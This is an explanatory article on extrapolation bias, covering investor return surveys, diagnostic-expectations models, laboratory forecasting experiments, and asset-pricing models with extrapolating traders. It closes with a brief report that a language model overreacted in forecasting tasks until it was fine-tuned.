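# Extrapolation bias: expecting recent trends to continue, in markets and in forecasts of AI

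## What extrapolation bias is and what investor surveys show

Extrapolation bias is the tendency to expect a recent trend to continue more strongly than the process producing it warrants. Economists know it best from the stock market, where people tend to forecast further large gains after prices rise and poor returns after a crash. They study it mostly by surveying people about the returns they expect and later comparing the answers with actual returns.

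Extrapolation is a bias only when a forecaster overestimates persistence, the share of today's deviation from the average that carries over to the next period, which runs from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it). Suppose a company's profits grow by 5% in a normal year and have just grown by 15%. If true persistence is 0.3, three of the extra ten points carry over, so the right forecast for next year is 8%. An analyst who forecasts 12% is treating persistence as 0.7. This is the analyst's implied persistence, and the bias is the gap between it and the true 0.3. In an industry where true persistence is 0.9, the right forecast is 14%, and an analyst who forecasts 12% has extrapolated too little. Diagnosing the bias therefore requires knowing something about how persistent growth is, as well as the forecast.

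Expectations are extrapolative when forecasts rise after recent rises and fall after recent falls. In most settings, that alone doesn't show that the forecaster is wrong. But for yearly returns on the stock market as a whole, it is hard to see how the forecaster could be right. After years of high returns, the returns that follow are "if anything, on average low" (Shleifer, 2019, *The Return of Survey Expectations*), so persistence from one year's return to the next is around zero, perhaps slightly below.

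### What investors ought to expect after a boom

The benchmark is rational expectations, the assumption that people forecast as well as their information allows, so that nobody could predict their errors from that information. People with rational expectations still get surprised, but they aren't too optimistic after every good year, because they would notice the pattern and correct for it. Shleifer recounts how this assumption ended an earlier tradition of survey research. If the structure of the economy determines what people believe, an economist with the right model can compute their beliefs without asking them.

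Economists use data such as dividends, prices and consumption to compute the model-based expected return, which is the return investors should expect according to a standard asset-pricing model. If a share pays a dividend of $4 a year, growing at 2% a year forever, a buyer who pays $100 earns 4% in dividends plus 2% in growth, or 6%. At a price of $200, with the same dividends, the buyer earns 2% plus 2%, or 4%. A high price therefore means a low return, unless dividends are about to grow faster. The economist John Cochrane found in 2008 that high prices relative to dividends have not historically predicted faster dividend growth.

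A well-known model by Cochrane and John Campbell offers one reason a rational person would pay $200. In the model, people judge their spending against a habit set by their past spending. In good times they spend well above that habit, worry less about risk, and accept a lower expected return on stocks, which pushes prices up. If the model is right, investors surveyed at the top of a boom should expect low returns.

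### Six surveys, 1963 to 2011

Investors tend to expect high returns after stocks have risen. *Expectations of Returns and Expected Returns* (Greenwood and Shleifer, 2014) compares six American surveys, of groups ranging from newsletter writers to chief financial officers, with one another, with the money flowing into stock funds, and with model-based expected returns. The table gives the main correlations, where 1 means that two series move together exactly, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they move in opposite directions. The last column uses the simplest model-based measure, dividends divided by price, and its figures should be close to 1 under rational expectations.

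| Survey | Who answers | Years | With Gallup | With flows into stock funds | With dividend-price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Individual investors | 1996–2011 | – | 0.69 | −0.33 |
| Graham-Harvey | Chief financial officers | 2000–2011 | 0.77 | 0.71 | −0.44 |
| American Association of Individual Investors | Its members | 1987–2011 | 0.64 | 0.42 | −0.31 |
| Investors Intelligence | Over 120 newsletters, rated by editors | 1963–2011 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.19 |
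| Shiller | Wealthy individuals | 1999–2011 | 0.39 | 0.51 | −0.55 |
| Michigan | US consumers | 2000–2005 | 0.61 | 0.40 | −0.57 |

The average correlation across all pairs of surveys is 0.43. The Michigan survey, which has only 22 observations, is the exception. Its answers are uncorrelated with the finance chiefs' and negatively correlated with Shiller's, although the negative correlation is based on 17 shared dates and is due entirely to the first three.

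The agreement between finance chiefs and newsletter writers is evidence that their survey answers are not random noise. The answers also match what people do with their money, since people buy stock funds in the months when they report high expectations. Many economists had thought survey answers were close to worthless. Owen Lamont, whom Greenwood and Shleifer quote, ranked them "just one rung up in the quality ladder above anecdotes."

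Gallup mostly asked people whether they felt optimistic or pessimistic, but for a few years it also asked for a percentage, and Greenwood and Shleifer used those answers to convert the whole series. The expected one-year return peaked at 14.27% in January 2000, close to the top of the dot-com boom, and reached its low of 3.9% in February 2009, close to the end of the worst crash in decades. An investor who believed the standard models would have expected roughly the reverse, with low returns after the boom and high returns after the crash. Expected returns averaged about 10.5%, while the market returned an average of 8.1% a year between 1997 and 2011.

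Greenwood and Shleifer regressed the expectations in each survey on the market's return over the previous twelve months and the level of prices relative to dividends. Expectations rise with both. In the Gallup data, the past year's return alone accounts for 61% of the variation, and a 20% rise in prices over the year adds about 1.8 percentage points to the expected return. A return from four quarters back counts for about a tenth as much as the latest quarter's. Earnings growth, unemployment and interest rates add little once past returns and prices are in the regression, which suggests that people extrapolate from the market and not from the economy. Shiller's survey is an exception, since the price level helps explain its respondents' answers but the past year's return explains almost nothing.

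Dividing that 1.8-point figure by the 20% rise gives a rough implied persistence of 0.09, meaning the average Gallup investor forecasts as though about 9% of a good year's return carries over into the next. This is much milder than the caricature of investors who expect last year's boom to repeat in full, but it is still too much if the true persistence is zero or negative.

The mismatch also appears with models that don't rely on dividends alone. A measure built from Campbell and Cochrane's habit model has a correlation of −0.48 with the Gallup survey and −0.53 with the survey of finance chiefs. One built from dividends and interest rates has a correlation of −0.57 with Gallup. A third, which compares consumption with wealth, is mostly unrelated to the surveys. Its correlation with Shiller's survey is positive, but at 0.37 it is still far below 1.

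If survey respondents had rational expectations, each extra point of expected return would go with one extra point of actual return, on average, giving a regression coefficient of one. For Gallup, Greenwood and Shleifer estimated a coefficient of −1.99 over the following twelve months, so higher expectations preceded lower returns. But that estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and expectations explain only about 6% of the variation in returns. The evidence that the coefficient differs from one is stronger. Greenwood and Shleifer could reject a coefficient of one for five of the seven measures (the six surveys plus an index that combines three of them), but not for the American Association's survey or Shiller's.

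Over thirty-six months the negative relation looks much firmer. The Gallup coefficient is about −7.5, clearly distinguishable from zero, and expectations explain 24% of the variation. This result still calls for some caution, because fifteen years of data contain only five separate three-year periods, and those years included two severe crashes.

### After the tariffs

The best recent record comes from the fund company Vanguard. Its *Investor behavior* (2025) explains that Vanguard has sent a short questionnaire to about 2,000 of its clients every other month since February 2017, in partnership with academic economists. Before the pandemic, Vanguard found that clients expected the market to return roughly 5% over the coming year. In 2024, a good year for the market, the average stayed above 6% all year, and clients were more optimistic than in any other year of the survey. That December,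 they expected 6.4% for 2025 and 7.6% a year over the next decade.

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced sweeping tariffs. Vanguard had a survey due on April 8, when the S&P 500 closed at 4,982.77, nearly 19% below its February record (Tallahatchie News, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/8/2025*, 2025). *Investor Beliefs and Expectation Formation* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average client expected to lose money over the following year, for the first time in the survey's history. Even in the COVID crash of March 2020, the average expected return had stayed between 1% and 2%. Clients also raised their estimate of the chance that stocks would fall by more than 30% within a year, from 6% to 12%.

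Active traders surveyed by the broker Charles Schwab were also pessimistic. In the first half of April, 57% of the 981 respondents were bearish about the next three months, up from 34% a quarter earlier, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Active Investors' Pessimism Hit a Two-Year High in April* (2025). Yet 61% said they would "buy the dip" if the turmoil continued, so being bearish did not always mean planning to sell.

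The next day, Trump paused most of the tariffs and the index jumped 9.5%, one of its biggest gains since World War II (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday, 4/9/2025*, 2025). By May 2 it had reached 5,687, slightly above its level before the tariff announcement (Weiss, *Stocks climb back to ‘Liberation Day’ levels after surprise jobs report*, 2025). On April 7, 2026, it closed at 6,616.85 (WTOP, *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 4/7/2026*, 2026). People who had expected a loss instead saw the index gain about 33% over the year, before dividends. That gain is so large partly because it is measured from near the market's low. Measured from just before the tariff announcement, it was about 16%.

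This fits Greenwood and Shleifer's pattern, but it is one episode, and the rebound began with a policy reversal that no one could have predicted from past prices. In February 2025, the month of the record high, 12.6% of clients already predicted negative returns, twice the usual share in 2024. Clients also put the odds of an economic or market disaster at 1.3 to 1.5 times the previous year's level, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Finds Surprising Drop in Investor Sentiment* (2025). Investors who only extrapolated from past returns would have been optimistic that month, so news evidently affects beliefs too.

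Ten-year forecasts are harder to explain. During the COVID crash, clients' ten-year forecasts for stocks and economic growth held steady or rose a little. After the tariff announcement, their forecast for stocks fell, while their forecast for growth edged up. Giglio and colleagues suggest that investors saw the pandemic as temporary and the tariffs as a lasting drag. That would explain the stock forecasts, but a lasting drag should also have lowered the growth forecasts.

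Long-run forecasts may also extrapolate, but from a longer stretch of history than a few bad weeks. Ilmanen and Maloney (2026), in *Understanding Return Expectations*, find that individual investors and equity analysts rely too heavily on the past three to ten years of returns or growth. Their forecasts conflicted most with those based on yields and valuations near the market peaks of 2000, 2021 and 2025 and the trough of 2009. Ilmanen and Maloney also caution against treating valuation-based forecasts as the truth, because even rational forecasts can be wrong for years.

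### Do people mean what they say?

This evidence relies on taking survey answers at face value, which some economists don't do. Cochrane has pointed out that "expect" has different meanings in economics and everyday speech. Economists mean the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Someone filling in a questionnaire may mean the most likely outcome, or just the one they hope for.

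This is a fair point about the level of the answers, but it does less to explain why they rise and fall. If people think the way the models assume, someone who always reports the most likely outcome should still give a lower number after a boom. Greenwood and Shleifer also note that the Michigan and Graham-Harvey surveys explicitly ask for a rate of return, and that it would be strange if chief financial officers did not know what a market return was. Gallup briefly asked investors a separate question about the lowest return they would accept. Their answers averaged 1.74 percentage points below the returns they expected, so they could tell the two ideas apart.

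Giglio and colleagues' data are evidence against the idea that people asked about stocks answer a question about the economy instead. Vanguard clients who expect faster economic growth tend to expect higher returns, but the correlation is only about 0.28, and in April 2025 their ten-year forecasts of growth and returns moved in opposite directions.

Cochrane suggests that people adjust their answers for risk. An extra dollar is worth more in a crash than in a boom, so a cautious person might give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. If a market is equally likely to gain 25% or lose 5%, the average return is 10%. Someone who gives the loss a weight of 70% and the gain 30% would answer 4%. If people answer this way, their forecasts could look irrational even when their underlying beliefs are sound.

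Economists can test this idea. For anyone who can trade freely, theory implies that a full risk adjustment lowers the expected return on stocks to exactly the risk-free rate, the return on a safe asset such as a Treasury bill. Adam, Matveev and Nagel (2020), in *Do Survey Expectations of Stock Returns Reflect Risk Adjustments?*, checked this against surveys of individuals, professional investors, economists and finance chiefs, going back to the 1980s. Expected stock returns exceeded Treasury yields by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the survey. Among individuals and finance chiefs, the gap widened when prices were high relative to dividends, which is further evidence against the idea.

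That test doesn't rule out a weaker version, in which respondents tilt their forecasts towards bad outcomes but not all the way down to the risk-free rate. Their forecasts should then be too low on average. Adam and colleagues found them about right on average, and too optimistic roughly as often as too pessimistic. They concede that choosing new weights for every month could match any set of answers, but such weights would no longer describe a plausible attitude to risk. Their test seems close to decisive against the risk-adjustment story, though Cochrane's simpler point about vocabulary is still a reason not to read too much into any single percentage.

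### Who extrapolates

Financial expertise does not obviously prevent extrapolation. Chief financial officers extrapolate recent trends in the stock market, and Shleifer reports that they do the same with their own companies' profits. They are too optimistic about earnings growth when past profits have been high and too pessimistic when past profits have been low, because they overestimate how persistent profitability is.

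The economists Magnus Dahlquist and Markus Ibert collected the return forecasts that big asset managers publish and found that these firms expect less from stocks, relative to safe assets, when valuations are high. This is what the standard models predict and the opposite of what retail investors do. Giglio and colleagues call the institutional evidence mixed, however. Dahlquist and Ibert's result holds only for one-year forecasts, and an earlier study of American institutional investors found no relation between their expectations and valuations. A difference in measurement probably explains little of the contrast with retail investors. These studies subtract the safe interest rate from expected returns and Greenwood and Shleifer did not, but Adam and colleagues subtracted it too and still found individuals more optimistic when prices were high.

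Ilmanen and Maloney likewise find institutional forecasts less extrapolative. A likely reason is that firms using yields and valuations to build their forecasts will mechanically lower them after a boom, whatever their staff feel. Vanguard provides an example of both kinds of forecast. In December 2024, its clients said they expected stocks to return 7.6% a year. A year later, its own forecasters expected US stocks to return 4% to 5% a year over the next five to ten years, as PLANADVISER reported.

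Individual forecasts also differ from one another far more than the average forecast moves over time. Giglio and colleagues find that the same people stay optimistic or pessimistic from one survey to the next, and that age, gender, wealth and other observable traits explain only 2% to 7% of these lasting differences. Recent returns also explain relatively little of the overall variation in beliefs. Extrapolation explains well why the average forecast rises and falls, but it explains little of why one Vanguard client expects a 10% return while another, with the same news and market history, expects 2%.

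## How forecasts come to overreact

In the simplest model of extrapolation, a forecaster follows a fixed rule, averaging past changes and giving older ones less weight. Suppose the latest quarter has a weight of 1/2, the quarter before it 1/4, the one before that 1/8, and so on. If prices rose by 8% last quarter, by 4% the quarter before and not at all before that, the forecast for next quarter is 4% plus 1%, or 5%. The forecasts of investors surveyed by Gallup roughly fit this pattern.

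The rule's weakness is that its weights never change, so it gives the same 5% whether price rises usually last for years or vanish within a quarter. In the 1950s, economists used a similar rule, called adaptive expectations, to model inflation. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer explain why economists abandoned it in *Overreaction and Diagnostic Expectations in Macroeconomics* (2022). If a central bank credibly announces that it will end inflation, people should expect lower inflation straight away. Under the fixed rule, they would expect it only after inflation had fallen. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection famous in 1976.

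### From red hair to forecasts

Diagnostic expectations are an attempt to model overreaction without a fixed rule. In this model, people overweight outcomes that the latest news has made more likely. *Diagnostic Expectations and Credit Cycles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2017) bases the model on the representativeness heuristic, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in the 1970s. This heuristic leads people to overestimate how common a trait is in a group when the trait is much more common there than elsewhere.

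Their example is hair colour. About 10% of Irish people have red hair, compared with 1% of people worldwide. Dark brown hair is more common than red among the Irish, but only 50% of them have it, compared with 85% of people worldwide. Someone who tries to picture an Irish person therefore thinks of red hair too readily. To get the person's estimate for each hair colour, the model takes the ratio of the Irish share to the world share, raises it to a power θ (theta), and multiplies it by the true Irish share. It then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The estimates are correct when θ is 0, but when θ is 1, red hair rises from 10% to 41% and dark brown hair falls from 50% to 12%.

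For forecasts, the comparison is between how likely each outcome is now and how likely it was before the latest news. After good news, good outcomes have gained the most probability, so they come to mind too easily. If persistence is constant and shocks follow a normal distribution, the model reduces to a short formula:

diagnostic forecast = rational forecast + θ × (rational forecast now − rational forecast one period earlier)

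Both rational forecasts are for the same future date, so the difference between them is the effect of the news. Take a company's profits, measured as a deviation from their average, with a persistence of 0.6 and a θ of 1. Profits have been at 0 and jump to 10. The rational forecast for the next period is now 6. Before the jump, the rational forecast for that same period was 0, so the diagnostic forecast is 6 + 1 × (6 − 0) = 12. The forecaster therefore expects profits to rise from 10 to 12, when the rational forecast is a fall to 6.

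| Period | Profits | Rational forecast for next period | Diagnostic forecast for next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

In period 3, profits are 6, as a rational forecaster expected. With no news, the extra term is zero, and the diagnostic forecast drops from 12 to 3.6. Optimism collapses without any bad news, which is how Bordalo and colleagues explain credit booms that end when nothing has gone wrong in the economy. This explanation relies on a questionable assumption, though. The model measures news against the rational forecast, so getting 6 after expecting 12 has no further effect on the forecaster, even though it must feel like bad news.

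If persistence is 0, a jump to 10 doesn't help predict the next period. The rational forecast stays at 0, so there is no change in it to exaggerate, and the model predicts no overreaction.

The model could also explain why people overlook dangers in good times. Suppose a crisis is any outcome more than two standard deviations below the average, which has a probability of about 2.3%. If good news makes the forecast one standard deviation too high, the perceived probability falls to about 0.1%. In calm periods a standard deviation is small, so even mildly good news can have this effect.

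### Testing for overreaction

Economists rarely know the true persistence of what people are forecasting. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko devised a test that doesn't require knowing it. The test compares forecast revisions with the errors that follow, where an error is the actual outcome minus the forecast. In the example, the forecast for period 3 rose from 0 in period 1 to 12 in period 2, a revision of 12. Profits turned out to be 6, so the error was −6. Forecasters are overreacting if upward revisions tend to be followed by negative errors, and underreacting if the errors tend to be positive, since they should then have revised by more. Under rational expectations, revisions and later errors are unrelated.

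Economists can find overreaction or underreaction in the same set of forecasts, depending on whether they test individual forecasts or the average. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual professional forecasters typically overreact to news, while the consensus (the average of their forecasts) underreacts. Both can be true because forecasters have different information. Suppose some news justifies raising a forecast by 10, but only half of the forecasters have heard it. Those forecasters overreact and raise theirs by 14, and the rest don't change theirs. The consensus then rises by 7, which is less than the 10 that the news justifies.

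*Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) describes weaknesses in the test. Random mistakes can look like overreaction, because a mistake that makes a forecast too high also makes the revision larger and the error more negative. The test is also imprecise when persistence is low, because good forecasts then hardly change.

The alternative is to estimate true persistence from past data and compare it with implied persistence. In 2017, Bordalo and colleagues did this for the credit spread, using forecasts from 1999 to 2014 by about 40 panelists from major financial institutions. The credit spread is the extra yield on medium-grade corporate bonds over ten-year Treasury bonds, and it is narrow when lenders are confident. When the past year's spread was one percentage point higher, the next year's spread was on average 0.39 points higher, but the panelists' forecasts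 were on average 0.65 points higher. The panelists were too optimistic between 2005 and 2008, when spreads were low, and too pessimistic during the crisis.

Bordalo and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have enough data for a strict test. Sixty-four quarters contain only a few swings in credit, and the 0.39 is imprecise. The gap between the two figures is statistically significant, but a sceptic could still say that nobody in 1999 knew how persistent spreads would be.

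### In the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can set the true persistence of a series. Afrouzi and colleagues recruited 207 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and assigned each a random series with one of six levels of persistence. Participants saw 40 past values on a chart, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, earning more for accurate forecasts. The implied persistence in the table is how much their forecasts for the next round rose for each one-point rise in the latest value.

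| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied persistence | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People extrapolated too much in every series except the one with a persistence of 1, where changes last. They overreacted most at a persistence of 0, where they should have ignored the latest value. Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2023) report the same pattern in the published version of the paper. In its *Internet Appendix*, they found that higher pay had no detectable effect on overreaction. Computer science and engineering students at MIT did about as badly, even when the instructions told them what type of process they were forecasting.

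Neither of the models above fits these results well. Implied persistence clearly changes from one series to another, whereas a fixed rule would keep it nearly constant. But it changes less than it would under diagnostic expectations. With the best-fitting θ of 0.34, diagnostic expectations give an implied persistence of about 0.73 when true persistence is 0.6, compared with 0.85 in the data. When true persistence is 0, they give 0, compared with 0.45 in the data.

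In *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (2025, revised July 2026), Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo found that participants overreacted even when they were told the true persistence, so the overreaction can't be explained by their guessing it too high. They gave 124 students at the University of Osaka the exact formula behind the series, including its persistence and the size of its shocks, and made them pass a quiz on it. Half of the students forecast a series with a persistence of 0 and half a series with 0.6. Their forecasts still implied a persistence of 0.64 when the truth was 0, and 0.76 when it was 0.6.

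These figures are for students who saw only the past values. Their consensus overreacted as well. The other students also received a private, imprecise hint about the current value. Individually they overreacted too, but their consensus underreacted. This is good evidence that a consensus underreacts because forecasters have different information.

But the 0.64 may be too high. Duffy and colleagues calculated implied persistence by comparing each student's forecasts of the current and next values in a round. A student whose two forecasts were similar within each round but varied arbitrarily between rounds would seem to believe in high persistence. Afrouzi and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing forecasts with the latest actual value, but their participants had to work out the process for themselves. Both experiments found overreaction at zero persistence despite having different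 weaknesses, so the effect is probably real.

### Wrong persistence or the wrong average?

Duffy and colleagues conclude that people overestimate persistence. Their students' forecasts implied a long-run average close to the true one of 75, but they also implied that deviations from it would fade more slowly than they really do. The researchers suggest that students started from the current value and adjusted too little towards the average. Among students who received hints and overreacted, 80% overestimated persistence, while only 13% overreacted purely because they trusted their hints too much.

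Afrouzi and colleagues argue that a mistaken belief about persistence can't explain long-range forecasts. Suppose the true persistence is 0.6, a forecaster believes it is 0.85, and the latest value is 10 above average. The right forecast for ten periods ahead is about 0.06 above average. The forecaster would predict about 2 above, because 0.85 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.2. Overreaction should therefore largely fade over long horizons. When they asked people for forecasts ten periods ahead, the overreaction didn't fade, and no single mistaken value for persistence could fit both the short-range and long-range forecasts.

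In their own model, the latest value distorts people's view of the long-run average. The latest value comes to mind without effort, but older data takes effort to use, so people use only some of it. After a high value, they overestimate the average, and this error doesn't shrink as they forecast further ahead. In the example, the model predicts that people's ten-period forecast will be roughly 4.5 above average, and its predictions fit the long-range data closely.

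They tested this by drawing attention away from the latest value. Some participants saw a red line on the chart at the true average, and others had to click on the value from ten periods earlier before each forecast. Each change reduced overreaction by about two-thirds. Telling people that the average was zero reduced it much less, by between a fifth and a third depending on the method, according to the *Internet Appendix*, and the statistical evidence for any effect was weak. People apparently need to have the average in front of them even when they already know it. That would also explain why the Osaka students overreacted despite having the formula.

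Duffy and colleagues asked only about the current value and the next one, so their results don't settle the dispute. Their students' forecasts implied an accurate average, but that is consistent with Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation. Someone's estimate of the average can rise after high values and fall after low ones and still be accurate on average over 40 rounds. Afrouzi and colleagues' explanation seems stronger because it covers long horizons, but overestimated persistence may describe forecasts one or two periods ahead well enough.

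Professional forecasters also seem to rely too heavily on the latest value. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, studied how their forecasts respond to economic shocks and found that forecasters tend to expect current conditions to continue. When the effects of a shock build up gradually and then fade, their forecasts underreact at first and overreact later. A study of only the first few months would therefore find the opposite bias from a study of the following year.

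Diagnostic expectations is still a useful model despite the laboratory results. Many economic series are fairly persistent, so its failure at zero persistence matters less outside the laboratory. Unlike a fixed rule, the model allows forecasts to respond to a change in the process, and it explains sudden reversals and neglected risks.

Later versions change what people compare the news with. If people compare the present with two periods ago, the forecast in period 3 of the example is 7.2 instead of 3.6, so optimism takes longer to collapse. Another version makes overreaction depend on how much uncertainty the news has removed, and also makes people too confident in their forecasts. A longer memory doesn't fix the problem at zero persistence, because the rational forecast never moves in that case.

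### Language models overreact too

Gao, Jiang and Yan (*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, 2026) gave Afrouzi and colleagues' forecasting task to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from 2025 that is far behind today's best. The model overreacted at every level of persistence. In the test of errors against revisions, its coefficient was −0.46 at a persistence of 0 and −0.26 at a persistence of 1. The coefficient at 0 is hard to interpret because random guesses would give about −0.5.

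Forecasts of actual stock returns provide clearer evidence. Gao and colleagues showed the model twelve months of returns for companies in the S&P 500, without names or dates, and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Each extra percentage point in the latest month's return raised the forecast by 0.39 percentage points, although individual stocks' returns tend to reverse slightly from one month to the next.

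They then fine-tuned the model by training it further on examples of the task. For the laboratory series, they used about 30,000 examples with the rational forecast as the answer. On new series, the coefficients shrank to between −0.07 and −0.03, none statistically distinguishable from zero. The new series had the same six levels of persistence as the training examples, so it is unclear how the model would do on a different kind of process.

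For stocks, Gao and colleagues trained the model on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. The effect of the latest month's return on the model's forecast fell from 0.39 to −0.12, so it now predicted a partial reversal. Earlier researchers had found that instructing a language model to forecast rationally made little difference. The extra training worked, and it cost a few hundred dollars.

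## How extrapolative beliefs move prices

Investors, unlike people in a forecasting experiment, can affect the series they are forecasting. Good news about profits raises share prices, which leads extrapolators to expect further gains. Their buying pushes prices above what the profits justify and seems to confirm their optimism. When price growth slows, their enthusiasm fades, and anyone who bought near the top earns a poor return.

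### A market with two kinds of trader

In the 2013 working-paper version of their survey study, Greenwood and Shleifer turned this loop into a small model. Fundamental traders buy when the price is below a share's value and sell when it is above. Extrapolators want more shares when the price is high and when it has just risen. If p is the price and f the value, the two groups demand:

fundamental traders: 0.75 f(t) + 0.25 f(t−1) − p(t)

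extrapolators: 0.17 p(t) + 0.34 [p(t) − p(t−1)]

The 0.25 is there because fundamental traders notice changes in value with a slight delay. The extrapolators' two numbers come from the Gallup survey, where expectations rose with both the price level and the past year's return. If the two groups can trade only with each other, one group's purchases must equal the other's sales, so the two demands add up to zero. Solving for the price gives:

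p(t) = [0.75 f(t) + 0.25 f(t−1) − 0.34 p(t−1)] / 0.49

Suppose that good news permanently raises an asset's value by 1%. Without extrapolators, the price would rise by 0.75% and then reach the full 1%, but with them it overshoots 1%.

| Period | Value | Price | Extrapolators' holdings | Price change in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.53 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.53 | 0.78 | −0.55 |
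| 2 | 1 | 0.98 | −0.02 | +0.38 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.36 | 0.36 | −0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | +0.18 |
| Long run | 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

After the news, a price that is high relative to value later falls, and one that is low later rises. Nobody's attitude to risk has changed, since the fundamental traders follow the same rule throughout. They profit by selling to the extrapolators when the price is high and buying the shares back when it is low. An economist who saw only prices and dividends might conclude that investors had become more willing to take risks in period 1 and less willing in period 2.

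Greenwood and Shleifer simulated 5,000 market histories. As in the real data, low prices relative to value predicted high returns, and high expectations among extrapolators predicted low returns.

The model is too crude to take its numbers literally. Real markets don't zigzag as the model's price does. In the model, the price also stays too high by 20% of the size of the news, because extrapolators respond to the level of the price as well as its changes. Greenwood and Shleifer also had to assume the relative strength of the two groups. In the formula above, making the extrapolators' demand about 18% stronger would be enough to make the swings grow instead of dying out.

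### Why rational investors don't fix the price

*X-CAPM* (Barberis, Greenwood and colleagues, 2014) tests whether smarter traders would do a better job of correcting the price, using a model where half or more of the investors extrapolate past price changes and the rest are fully rational. Both groups plan their saving and spending over an infinite lifetime, and the rational investors know exactly how the extrapolators think.

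The rational investors still correct only part of the overpricing. After a big rise, they know that the shares cost too much, but they also know that extrapolators will remember the rise for a while and keep buying. This buying keeps near-term returns from being especially low, so the rational investors reduce their holdings only slightly.

In a model by Barberis and colleagues, yearly price changes are 30% more volatile when half of the investors are extrapolators than in a fully rational market. When three-quarters are, volatility nearly doubles. These figures probably depend on extrapolators reacting more strongly than real investors do. A 20% rise over the past year adds about 8 percentage points to an extrapolator's forecast in the model, compared with 1.8 points in the Gallup survey. Barberis and colleagues say the values they use are close to their own estimates from surveys, but the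 gap between the model and the Gallup survey is a reason to treat the 30% figure with caution.

Extrapolators lose money to rational investors, but only slowly. If each group starts with half the wealth, extrapolators still have 40% on average after 50 years. In reality, they also earn wages, and new inexperienced investors keep arriving.

In the model, price changes tend to reverse over every horizon, whereas real markets have some short-run momentum. The model also doesn't explain why trading is so heavy at the peak of a bubble, or why some sophisticated investors buy into one.

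### Extrapolating returns or profits

Investors can also overprice shares by extrapolating profit growth, even if they don't expect unusually high returns. In the earlier example, a share pays $4 a year and its dividends grow at 2%, so an investor who wants a 6% return would pay $100. If recent rapid profit growth leads investors to expect dividends to grow at 4%, they will pay $200, because a 2% dividend yield plus 4% growth still makes 6%.

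If growth turns out to be 2%, investors will earn 4% a year at best, and much less if the price falls back to $100. But if surveyed at the top of the boom, they would have said they expected 6%, the same as always. Extrapolating profits can therefore explain why high prices come before low returns, but not why people expect higher returns after a boom, so Barberis and colleagues made the investors in their model extrapolate price changes. Both kinds of extrapolation could occur in the same market.

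The main evidence on profits comes from stock analysts' forecasts. In *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2024) combined forecasts for S&P 500 companies made between 1981 and 2015 into an index of expected long-term earnings growth (over roughly the next three to five years) and compared it with later stock returns. The table shows how much of the variation in returns each type of forecast accounts for.

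| Forecast of earnings growth | Return over 1 year | Over 3 years | Over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| In the coming year | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| In the year after that | 0% | 0% | 6% |

High forecasts of long-term profit growth were followed by low returns. Short-term forecasts probably predict returns so poorly because they mostly reflect the current level of profits. In 2009, for example, expected profit growth for the coming year peaked because profits had collapsed and analysts expected a rebound.

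Bordalo and colleagues also found that analysts overreact. After analysts raised their long-term forecasts, earnings growth tended to fall short of those forecasts, and stock returns were low. An upward revision of one standard deviation, which is fairly large, was associated with a stock investment being worth about 12% less after five years. Unlike the economic forecasters in the previous section, the analysts overreacted even as a group. The pattern also appeared among individual companies, and it held when the researchers excluded the years around the dot-com crash and the financial crisis.

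### Do the forecasts add anything to prices?

Iachan and Riva (2024), in *Subjective beliefs, disagreement, and market return predictability*, reproduced the main result, but it disappeared when they accounted for valuations, measured by the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio. This ratio compares prices with an average of past earnings so that one bad year doesn't distort it.

In data up to 2015, a long-term growth forecast one standard deviation higher went with a five-year return 0.47 standard deviations lower. Adding the price-earnings ratio changed the figure from −0.47 to +0.17, which isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. With data up to 2022, adding the ratio changed it from −0.45 to +0.02. A test that used only the data available at each date gave no strong evidence that analysts' forecasts improved on the price-earnings ratio.

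Bordalo and colleagues had included a price-earnings ratio too, and their result survived, but their ratio used current earnings, which made it more erratic. The comparison may also be unfair, because if optimism raises prices and high prices lead to low returns, controlling for prices removes the effect the researchers are looking for.

Iachan and Riva reply that prices and forecasts often diverge. In the 1980s, for instance, valuations rose while analysts became more pessimistic. They add that the price-earnings ratio predicts returns better than analysts' beliefs do, though it should predict returns less well if it were just a noisy measure of those beliefs.

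This shows that prices reflect something that analysts' forecasts miss, which could still be optimism. Analysts are only part of the market, and prices may be a better guide to what investors believe. The forecasts seem to add little to a good valuation ratio for predicting returns. That doesn't settle whether overoptimism causes the low returns, and forty years of data contain only about eight separate five-year periods for testing this.

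### The rival explanation

The main alternative explanation is that investors require lower returns in good times, as in the habit model from the first section. Prices alone can't show which explanation is right. Stocks tend to be expensive when people are spending more than they are used to. Economists had taken this as evidence for habit models, but it also happens in the X-CAPM.

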